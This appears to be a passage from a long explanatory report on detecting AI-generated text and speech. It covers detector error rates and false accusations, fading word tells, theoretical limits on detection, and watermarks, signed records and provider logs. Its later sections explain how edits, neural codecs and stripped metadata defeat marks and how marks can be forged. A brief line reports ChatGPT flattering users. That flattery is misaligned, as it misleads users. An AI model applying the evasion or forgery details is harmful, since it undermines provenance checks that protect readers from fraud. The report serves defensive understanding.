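Each detector had trouble with a different model, so a good result on one new model doesn't predict the result on the next. This test contained no human writing. The COLING detector's low miss rates are less impressive because it flagged most human texts in the earlier test.

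On a third dataset, combining all four classifiers raised the average F1 score of the PAN detectors to 94.6, from 64.0 for the best single classifier. However, the machine texts in that dataset came from older models, including GPT-3.5.

### Newer models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can also act as a detector if a user asks it who wrote a text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three periods. Each model wrote 1,000 texts on set topics, most of them 150 to 300 words long, then judged its own texts, the other models' texts and 1,000 human texts.

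| Models used as detectors | Missed texts by 2023–24 models | Missed texts by 2024–25 models | Missed texts by 2026 models | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest models labelled nearly everything human, and the middle group made many errors of both kinds. The 2026 models were about 24 times as likely to label a text "machine" when another 2026 model had written it as when a human had. For both older groups, this likelihood ratio was 1.4. Researchers disagree about whether detection must, in theory, fail as models improve, but in this experiment the detectors improved more than the writing did.

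The 2026 detectors missed 13.4% of texts by 2026 models, about twice their miss rate for texts by the 2024–25 models. Texts by Claude Opus 4.7 were the hardest to detect overall. Models had no consistent advantage in recognising their own texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector on average, was worse at recognising its own texts than those of other 2026 models.

These results may somewhat overstate how well detection works. The human texts came from a public dataset, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them, which could help those models classify the texts as human. The machine texts were also complete answers to straightforward prompts, with no human editing, and rewording generally makes machine-written text harder to detect.

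A model's explanation of its verdict is not reliable evidence either. Mixtral, one of the oldest models, mentioned coherence in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified machine-written text and in 85.6% when it mistook such text for human writing. Listeners judging synthetic voices similarly cited pauses and intonation both when they were right and when they were wrong.

### False accusations

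A school or publisher that wants to avoid false accusations has to set a strict threshold and miss more machine texts. Under the standard model of detection scores, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of human texts and 90% of machine texts would catch only about 59% of machine texts if set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. If set to wrongly flag 0.1%, it would catch about 30%. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tufts and colleagues that found this kind of decline in practice.

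Turnitin, whose commercial detector is widely used at universities, reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human documents and fewer than 4% of human sentences. Pudasaini and colleagues cite these company figures from a 2023 post, and they don't measure how well the product detects text from current models. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 honest essays. At 4% per sentence, and assuming independent errors, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have an 87% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence, so teachers are likely to see isolated flags in honest work.

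Outside tests can give higher false-positive rates. Geng and Poibeau cite one in which a detector wrongly identified up to 8% of genuine research abstracts as machine-written.

A detector's false-positive rate can also be much higher for some writers than its average. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported experiments in which several detectors appeared to be biased against people writing English as a second language. For detectors that measure predictability, a plausible reason is that people with smaller vocabularies are more likely to choose common words and familiar phrases, which lower the perplexity of the text.

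Later work supports the concern. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study by Li and Wan in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Giray argues that false alarms disproportionately affect non-native speakers and scholars with a distinctive style.

But the bias may not always run in the same direction. In the PAN dataset, a grammar checker found about 2.0 mistakes per 100 words in the human texts and 1.1 in the machine texts. A detector trained on this dataset might therefore treat a learner's mistakes as evidence of a human author. In COLING the figures were about 2.1 and 1.9, so mistakes would be much weaker evidence for a detector trained on that dataset. The newest models in Yuan and colleagues' study also had a false alarm rate of only 3.6%, about a tenth of the previous group's, but learners could still face a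 higher rate because this is an average over a mixed collection of texts. A university that uses a detector would need to test it on essays that its own second-language students wrote without AI.

In some disputed cases, a detector may be right about the wording even though the work is original. Geng and Poibeau give the example of a researcher who uses a language model to translate or polish their own work. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the research would be better evidence of who did the work.

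## Why do tells disappear, and how fast?

A tell loses its value when machines stop producing it or when people start using it too. It disappears from machine output because developers fix a habit that annoys customers, because publicity makes the habit a target, or because users delete it before anyone else reads the text. People also pick up habits from the chatbots they use. The speed varies greatly. "Delve" began to decline in scientific abstracts within weeks of becoming notorious, while "underscores", another word chatbots often use, was still spreading in 2025.

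### Em dashes and annoyed customers

By 2025 many readers took the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, as a sign of ChatGPT. According to ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions*, people called it the "ChatGPT hyphen", although it is not a reliable sign. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot kept using em dashes after users asked it to stop. On 14 November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would comply if users put the request in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations.

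The default did not change. Heise's *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI's statement that users have to ask explicitly for no dashes, and Gizmodo noted that some who had asked still got them. This tell therefore fades first among people who want to hide their use of a chatbot. A dash can still expose a careless user, but the absence of dashes is now even weaker evidence of a human author.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had already promised to fix ChatGPT's manner after users complained that it flattered them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*).

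Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) point out in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* that writers may remove suspect features even from text they wrote themselves. They also mention automated tools that add typing errors, for writers who fear that a polished text will look artificial.

### Blinking in fake videos

The best-known early example comes from video. *In Ictu Oculi* (2018) proposed detecting fake videos of faces by their lack of blinking, because the software of the time reproduced blinking poorly. *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020) suggests that natural blinking was hard to imitate because few pictures online show people with their eyes closed.

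By 2020 the faces in fake videos did blink, on average 2.2 times in ten seconds, compared with 4.8 times in the real videos. The same study gives 3.4 as the usual rate in everyday life, so the fakes were about as far below normal as the real videos were above it. A viewer who counted blinks could easily have mistaken a calm speaker for a fake.

Publicity may have helped to remove the blinking tell, since forgers can learn from a published cue what to fix. But the two studies used different videos, and developers trying to make faces more lifelike would probably have improved the blinking anyway. Missing breaths stopped being useful evidence of synthetic speech in a similar way.

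### Counting excess words

Scientific papers provide the best-dated evidence, because every paper has a date and millions predate ChatGPT. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

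For each word, they calculated the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, p. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to find the expected share, q. Two measures describe the excess:

gap = p − q

ratio = p ÷ q

The ratio of actual to expected frequency is useful for finding rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Common words are easier to find by the gap between the two frequencies. For example, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

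New research topics also change vocabulary, but they mostly add nouns. The excess words of the pandemic years were almost all about the subject, such as the drug name "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 379 excess style words, two-thirds of them verbs.

Kobak and colleagues then combined words to estimate what share of abstracts a language model had processed. The share containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the gap was 13.4 points. The average, 13.5%, is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without using any of these words. The method gives an estimate for the whole collection but can't identify which abstracts a model processed.

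Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate and applied it to 1.2 million full papers. The simple gap between the observed and expected share of texts containing a marker word is too low, because some authors who used a model would have used the word anyway. Dividing the gap by 1 − q, where q is the expected share, corrects for this. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the corrected minimum is 17 ÷ 67, or about 25%. Using large sets of words, they estimated that a model had helped write or edit 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025 alone.

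### The rise and fall of "delve"

Some of the models' best-known words became rarer even as use of the models grew. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million papers from the publisher MDPI. The table shows the share of papers containing four of the words. The last two columns give rough estimates of the likelihood ratio for finding the word in a paper. We assume that unaided authors still used each word as often as in 2022, and that models had helped with 52% of papers in 2024 and 77% in 2025, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical research.

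| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Likelihood ratio, 2024 | Likelihood ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 18 | 5 |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 15 | 8 |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% | 42 | 42 |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% | 2.5 | 2.6 |

On these assumptions, "delve" lost most of its value as evidence in a year, while "underscores" lost none. "Underscores" spread in 2025, as one would expect if more authors used models and the models used the word as often as before. "Enhance" was always weak evidence because so many people already used it.

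A ratio of 42 is unusually high for a single style word. It applies to a whole paper of several thousand words, and it is evidence only that a model helped somewhere, perhaps by correcting the English. It would also fall quickly if researchers started using the word themselves. If unaided authors now used "underscores" in 3% of papers, the ratio for 2025 would be about 10.

Geng and Trotta (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025) think that authors began to avoid "delve" because it had become notorious. In March and April 2024, several studies named words that ChatGPT overused. From April, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in arXiv abstracts. Other researchers had attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o, but the decline began before OpenAI released that model in May. Geng and Trotta argue that a change of model would have taken longer to show in the abstracts.

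They also found that use of "significant" kept rising, although they had named it as a ChatGPT word at about the same time. Their paper had received 11 citations, compared with 58 and 87 for the two papers that made "intricate" notorious, so fewer authors would have known to avoid "significant". The word is also so ordinary that it arouses little suspicion.

Removing a listed word takes little effort. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The four words became much less frequent in its output but did not disappear.

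Newer models also contributed to the later decline. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between late 2022 and December 2025 rewrite abstracts that predate ChatGPT. The newer models largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". But when asked for titles, they favoured "via" and "beyond", and both words became unusually common in real arXiv titles from 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall of "delve" in 2.5 million full papers, and suggest that both new models and public awareness played a part.

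Most chatbot words have not faded. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 words that had surged since 2022 and only 71 that had risen and then dropped. In Thelwall and Kousha's list, drawn mostly from earlier studies of chatbot vocabulary, 30 of 80 terms became less common in 2025. The two studies define a decline differently, but the contrast fits the idea that well-known chatbot words fade sooner.

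The replacements are often useless to a reader. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) identified "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight" as the common words that best separated abstracts of 2025 from those of 2022. Such words are closer to signal traces than to tells, because they help researchers measure a large collection but nobody would suspect an author for writing "offer".

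Korean abstracts show a similar turnover. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, analysed 398,296 of them and found that the shift towards LLM-associated wording began in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. By 2026 the verb *sisahada*, "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of Korean abstracts, against an expected 5.3%. The set of overused words changed between 2025 and 2026 as new generations of models appeared. A list of suspicious words compiled in 2024 would therefore miss many of the current ones in both languages.

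People may still be using machines after a tell disappears. Jagadeesan and colleagues show why with a mathematical model of a writer who weighs the quality of the text against the effort of writing it, the effort of editing out a tell and the penalty for getting caught. The tell becomes more common when the writer gains access to a language model, and less common once readers start to penalise it. But the writer may end up using the language model more, because once they have to edit out its worst mannerism anyway, they may as well rely more on what it does well. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that this rise and fall was more common among words in arXiv abstracts after ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods.

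### People who talk like chatbots

A researcher can paste "delve" into a paper without saying it aloud, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for chatbot words in podcasts (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). They used software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

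From 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. By the end of the data, it was 15% less common than expected, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. The chatbot's choice of synonym was random for each participant, so the difference must come from the conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts for days or spreads to writing.

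Adoption on the scale seen in the podcasts would weaken a tell but not eliminate it. If people use a word 44% more often and machines use it as before, its likelihood ratio falls by about 31%, for example from 18 to 12.5. Kobak and colleagues can't separate words people adopted from words a model supplied, but they expect adoption to have a much smaller and slower effect. Holzwarth and colleagues agree, but note that this assumption becomes less safe each year after ChatGPT's release.

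### Is there a mathematical limit?

If models keep getting better at imitating people, all differences might eventually become too small to use. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every possible detector that depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between machine text and human text. For any set of texts, such as all those containing "delve", a machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if machines and people write exactly alike and 1 if their texts never overlap.

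At any threshold, a detector picks out a set of texts to call "machine", so its hit rate can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than TV. Plotting the highest possible hit rate against the false alarm rate and taking the area under the line gives a limit on the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

If TV is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false alarm rate, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts.

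Individual texts can provide strong evidence even when TV is low. In the last example, a flagged text could have a likelihood ratio of 21. If 1% of machine texts contained leftover chatbot code and no human text did, the code would be conclusive wherever it appeared, even if the other 99% were indistinguishable from human writing.

The theorem implies that detection gets harder over time only if we also assume that better models have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial text and in four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They could not measure TV directly for real text, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which hides most differences in word choice.

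After learning to imitate human writing, modern chatbots are also trained to give answers that people prefer. Lee cites research by Juzek and Ward, which concluded that words such as "delve" probably come from this later training. It can make a model's writing less like ordinary human writing even as the model improves. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the newest models were also the best detectors.

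Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but reply that it applies to one sample at a time. With more samples from the same source, or longer ones, small differences add up, and the TV between whole collections approaches 1. Their theorem gives the number of samples, n, that the best possible detector needs to reach a target AUC of A. Apart from a constant factor, it is

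n ≈ (1 ÷ TV²) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − A)]

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, and that a detector calls a collection "machine" if more than half of its texts have the feature:

| Texts from the same source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
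| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | about 50 |

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey Chakraborty co-wrote, calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. The reply works well for Chakraborty and colleagues' own example, a social media account with hundreds of posts. It works less well for a teacher or a bank clerk, who usually has only one essay or one short call to judge.

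The simple version of the reply also assumes that the samples are independent and that a machine produced all of them or none. The main difficulty is that "human writing" covers many different people. All the posts on one account may come from a person who happens to write like a chatbot, just as fifty sentences with falling intonation may come from one monotonous narrator. With more posts, we would learn more about the writer's habits, but not whether the writer is a person. Building the best possible detector also requires knowing how often machines and people produce each text, and a new model changes those frequencies.

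### How long tells last

The table brings together the tells with the clearest dates, including several from earlier sections.

| Tell | First report | Evidence of decline | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural systems misreading numbers | 2016, Sproat and Jaitly | Claude Opus 4.8 wrote number names almost perfectly in 2026 | The leading speech system in a December 2026 comparison still got 2.6% of numbers, dates and units wrong |
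| Missing blinks in fake video | 2018, *In Ictu Oculi* | Fakes blinked by 2020, though less often than people in real videos | Already unreliable in 2020 |
| Tortured phrases | 2021, Cabanac and colleagues | No dated series | Still used to screen papers for rewording software |
| Invented references | By 2023 | None in published papers | About ten times as many biomedical papers affected in early 2026 as in 2023 |
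| Missing breaths in synthetic speech | By 2024 | Many fakes seemed to contain breaths by 2026 | Unreliable |
| "Delve" | Early 2024 | Fell in arXiv abstracts from April 2024 and in MDPI papers in 2025 | About four times as common in MDPI papers in 2025 as in 2022 |
| "Underscores" | 2024, in a preprint by Kobak and colleagues | None by 2025 | In 22.8% of MDPI papers in 2025 |
| Em dashes | By 2025, in users' complaints | ChatGPT began to follow requests to avoid them in November 2025 | Default unchanged at that time |

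These dates do not support a general half-life for tells. Two words from the same models, counted in the same papers, faded at very different speeds. Between 2024 and 2025, the excess use of "delve" over its 2022 level fell by 64%, which would give a half-life of about eight months if the decline continued at that rate. The excess use of "intricate" fell by 24%, a half-life of about two and a half years. "Underscores" had not started to decline, and invented references were becoming more common. Journals also publish papers months after the authors write them, so these figures lag behind the models. Most tells in speech have no yearly series. Listeners caught fake voices almost as often in 2026 as in 2021, but that comparison combines many systems and cues.

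A tell can also persist after the best models stop producing it, because people keep using older systems. Anyone who downloaded a free voice-cloning program in 2022 can still run it, and a company may keep the same synthetic voice on its phone line for years. Many authors use whichever chatbot is cheapest or already familiar. A slip that the newest systems no longer make can still reveal machine-generated speech or writing, but its absence becomes weaker evidence of a person as more people switch to those systems.

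## What can watermarks and signed records prove that tells cannot?

Tells are accidental, and developers often remove them. Companies add watermarks and signed records so that software can find them later, and these marks can persist even as synthetic speech and writing improve. A watermark can also be far stronger evidence than a misread number or a favourite word, but it shows only that a particular company's system probably produced or processed the material. Failing to find one shows little, because many systems add no mark, and editing or converting a file can destroy one.

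### A watermark made of word choices

A language model builds text from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. A text watermark uses these free choices to leave a pattern. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple method. Before the model picks each token, the software takes three steps:

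1. It puts the previous token into a fixed formula, which gives a number.
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It raises the scores of all the green tokens by a fixed amount. The model then picks a token at random in the usual way, with green tokens now more likely.

Anyone who knows the formula can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the language model. A company can publish the formula or keep it secret.

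In the researchers' main test, half the vocabulary was green, and the increase multiplied the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two words had been equally likely and only one was green, the green one now had an 88% chance. If the model had given a red word a 99% probability and the only alternative was green, it would still choose the red word about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore has the most effect when the model has little preference between words.

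A person who knows nothing about the lists should use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test compares the number of green tokens, g, with the number expected among T tokens when a share γ of the vocabulary is green:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the tokens are green. An unmarked passage of that length would average 100 green tokens, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7.1, so z = 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

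The same share of green tokens means much more in a long passage than in a short one:

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of this score in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | about 3% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a passage as watermarked if its z-score is above 4, which should happen by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked passages. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small watermarked model, so the likelihood ratio of a detection is about 33,000. The best human result in Russell and colleagues' experiment, a majority verdict from five experienced readers, had a ratio of perhaps 50.

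The false alarm rate is calculated from theory, and it can be wrong when a text repeats itself. The lists depend on the previous token, so the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 50 times gains 50 green tokens, even if a person wrote it. Counting each pair only once fixes this.

Predictable text is harder to watermark. Almost any person or model would finish "The quick brown fox" the same way, so the model has no free choice of words that could carry a pattern. Most of the passages the test missed were predictable, and they often repeated human writing the model had memorised.

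### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. As *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes it, the software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the same token can appear more than once. A secret key and the last few tokens of the text determine each candidate's score in each round. The software compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, and the last one left becomes the next token.

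In the version that *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses, each score is simply 0 or 1, ties go to a random winner, and there are 31 rounds. A real tournament of that length would need more than two billion candidates, so the software calculates each token's chance of winning. If a token has probability p before a round, its probability afterwards is

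p × (1 + s − r)

where s is the token's score in that round and r is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1.

If the words "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, and "overcast" scores 1 while "grey" scores 0, then r is 0.5 and the probability of "overcast" rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. After different preceding words, the scores may be reversed. Over many contexts, each word still appears half the time.

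The green list doesn't have this property. If a model gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the green-list settings above would make the rarer word appear about 2.3% of the time, averaged over all the possible colourings. The tournament leaves the average at 1%. (SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, with more than two candidates per match, that does change the averages.)

To check a text, the software recalculates the scores with the key. About half of the scores should be 1 in unmarked text, and more than half in marked text. A developer can also train a detector to weigh the scores. However, *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a rival watermark, reports that SynthID-Text's trained detector became much less accurate on text unlike its training material. Ordinary detectors of machine writing have the same weakness.

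Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a trial in which Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some users of its Gemini chatbot and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked model. The ratings did not differ significantly, and people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The trial is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but it doesn't measure how often the watermark can be detected. Anthropic now uses a version of the method in its Claude models.

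OpenAI has released detection figures for its text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table compares these results, assuming the false alarm rate stays the same after editing.

| Watermark | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
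|---|---|---|
| Green list, small model of 2022 | about 33,000 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI, unedited text | 80 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI, a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 0.84 |

The models, methods and thresholds all differ, so the first row doesn't show that the green list is a better design. But OpenAI's figures are the more realistic guide to what a teacher could expect from a current chatbot. A ratio of 80 is strong evidence, but once someone has edited the text, failing to find a watermark is almost worthless as evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

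### Who wrote the marked text?

A text watermark is evidence about who chose the words, which often differs from who did the work. When Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words remain the author's, and there may be too few changes for a watermark to be detected. A translation of the same essay carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though a person had all the ideas. Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

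A watermark can't show whether an AI wrote a text or only edited it, which limits its use against false authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office's own press release could end up with a watermark because Claude tidied it up. A commentary from CEPA, a policy research institute, makes the same objection about students. It accepts that universities have a real problem, and cites a study in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers escaped detection. But it argues that a watermark can't distinguish a student who had a chatbot write an essay from one who wrote the essay and asked the chatbot to improve the English. A teacher who finds a watermark therefore has a reason to ask for drafts, but no proof of cheating.

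A missing mark has many possible explanations. Someone may have written the passage themselves, used an unmarked model, or rewritten the machine's text. The passage may also be too short for a mark to be detected. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's software can't detect text from ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT marks it.

Watermarks are harder for outsiders to detect without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine whether a Claude model was watermarked using only its answers. A published test found no watermark in any of ten set-ups on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in the model's word choices, but the result was inconclusive because the model had refused some versions of the request much more often than others, which broke a condition set in advance. In practice, a reader who wants to check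 a text has to rely on the company that holds the key.

### A watermark in the sound

An audio watermark is a faint sound added to a recording. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a system from researchers at Meta and two other organisations that uses two neural networks trained together. The first produces a sound to add to the recording, and the second estimates whether the mark is present at each of 16,000 points in each second of audio.

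The training gives the networks conflicting goals. It rewards the first network for keeping the added sound inaudible, mainly by hiding it under louder sounds of similar pitch, and rewards both networks when the second finds the mark. The researchers also filtered the training recordings, slowed them or added noise to them, so that the mark would survive such changes. They removed the mark from random stretches so that the second network would learn exactly where it starts and stops. Listeners gave marked recordings an average quality score of 77 out of 100, compared with about 80 for the originals.

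Because AudioSeal checks each moment separately, it can pick out a few synthetic words in an otherwise genuine recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners found less than a third of the synthetic speech in such clips. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. A company could use these to record which of its models made the speech. In tests with 1,000 models, San Roman and colleagues nearly always identified the right one.

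Voice conversion doesn't read text, so it never produces a misread date. A watermark can still expose it if the developer of the conversion software adds one.

AudioSeal copes well with ordinary compression but badly with some neural codecs. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested how often its detector found the mark afterwards:

| Processing | Marks found |
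|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% |
| A neural codec, at its three tested settings | 55%, 77% and 91% |
| A second neural codec | 0% |

The detector raised no false alarms in these tests, so a mark it found remained strong evidence. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) similarly found that AudioSeal survived one neural codec but failed completely after four others. An ordinary codec is designed to preserve the sound wave as a listener would hear it, but a neural codec may keep only the information needed to rebuild the speech, so it can easily drop an inaudible watermark. Developers can also train a watermark to survive neural codecs. When the researchers trained one on two such codecs, it withstood a wider range of processing than AudioSeal did, but it still scored below 90% on both codecs.

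Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echo and room noise, and can slightly change the speed. AudioSeal's training included all three changes. But *NeuMark* (2026), which tested several audio watermarks, found that speed changes remained difficult for all of them. Good results with MP3 files therefore don't guarantee that a mark will survive re-recording.

Watermarks are even harder to detect in a phone call, because mobile networks usually compress speech far more heavily than music files are compressed, and they remove its highest and lowest frequencies. Neural codecs could erase the watermarks altogether if phone and messaging services adopt them. The bank would also need the right detection software for each voice company and would have to run it during the call, though AudioSeal's detector is fast enough for live audio.

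### Signed records

A signed record is a note attached to a file. The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group that calls them Content Credentials. AI developers, camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use the standard.

When a camera or program creates a file, it writes a note of how it made it. It also calculates a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content. Then it signs the note and the hash with a secret digital key. To check the file, another program recalculates the hash and tests the signature against the signer's public certificate. If someone has changed the picture, the sound or the note, the check fails.

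A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the content has not changed since, which is more than any watermark can show. The signature is practically impossible to forge without the secret key. The record may also include the name of the tool and a list of edits, while a watermark may contain no information beyond its own presence.

But the signature doesn't make the note true. A signed recording from a trustworthy device shows that the device recorded a sound, but the sound may have been a voice clone played through a loudspeaker. A record that Claude attaches to a picture shows that Claude made or processed the file, so a real photograph could carry one if Claude had only converted the file.

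Signed records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several things that can remove them, including uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format. When a platform strips the record, the file looks just like one that never had a record, so OpenAI's public checking tool returns no conclusion when it finds nothing. Plain text pasted into an email cannot carry such a record, and neither can an ordinary phone call.

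OpenAI uses both methods on its images because the watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the record, and the record holds details that the watermark can't. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law and recommends a similar combination for text. Forgers can misuse marks that survive editing, while signatures that nobody can forge are easy to remove.

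### Providers' own logs

A company that runs a chatbot or voice service can also keep a copy of everything it generates and compare a doubtful text or recording with those copies. This method needs no hidden pattern, so it works on predictable text such as computer code, which offers few word choices that could carry a watermark.

A long exact match between a text and a company's log of its system's output shows that the system produced those words, and the log can also show when. It doesn't show who thought of them, because a user may have pasted in an essay and asked for a corrected copy. If the company also kept the user's request, it could check whether that happened, which neither a watermark nor a signed record allows. A short match is much weaker evidence, because many people write phrases like "Thank you for your patience" without help.

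If a text matches nothing in a company's records, someone may have reworded it or used another company's system, or the company may have deleted the record before the search. Developers also have no log of text from open-weight models, which anyone can download, when people run them on their own computers.

Keeping a log reduces users' privacy, because the company has to store what they generate and somebody has to decide who may search it. Puccetti treats logs as a supplement to watermarks for general-purpose chatbots and sees a stronger case for them in education, where a school could run its own system and let tutors see how students used it.

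### Forged marks and tools without marks

A forger can deliberately use a watermark to implicate the wrong source, whereas a tell can do so by chance. Puccetti describes the simplest case, in which somebody takes watermarked text from a chatbot and changes a few words so that it says something vile. Most of the watermark remains, so the company appears to have produced text that its model never generated. Adding a signed record doesn't fully solve this, because the forger can remove the record before changing the text.

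A forged watermark can also make genuine material look fake. AudioSeal's code is public, so a politician's supporters could add its mark to a genuine but embarrassing recording and then cite the mark as proof that the recording is synthetic. A company can reduce this risk by training its own version and keeping it secret, but then the public can't check recordings without the company's help. Anyone relying on a mark in a dispute needs to know who could have added it.

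Tools that add no mark are a more basic problem. A person who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks each token and can leave the watermark out. Free voice-cloning programs that predate these schemes also add no mark. Fraudsters have good reason to choose such tools, so marks will be least common in the fraudulent calls that a bank most needs to detect.

### Current adoption

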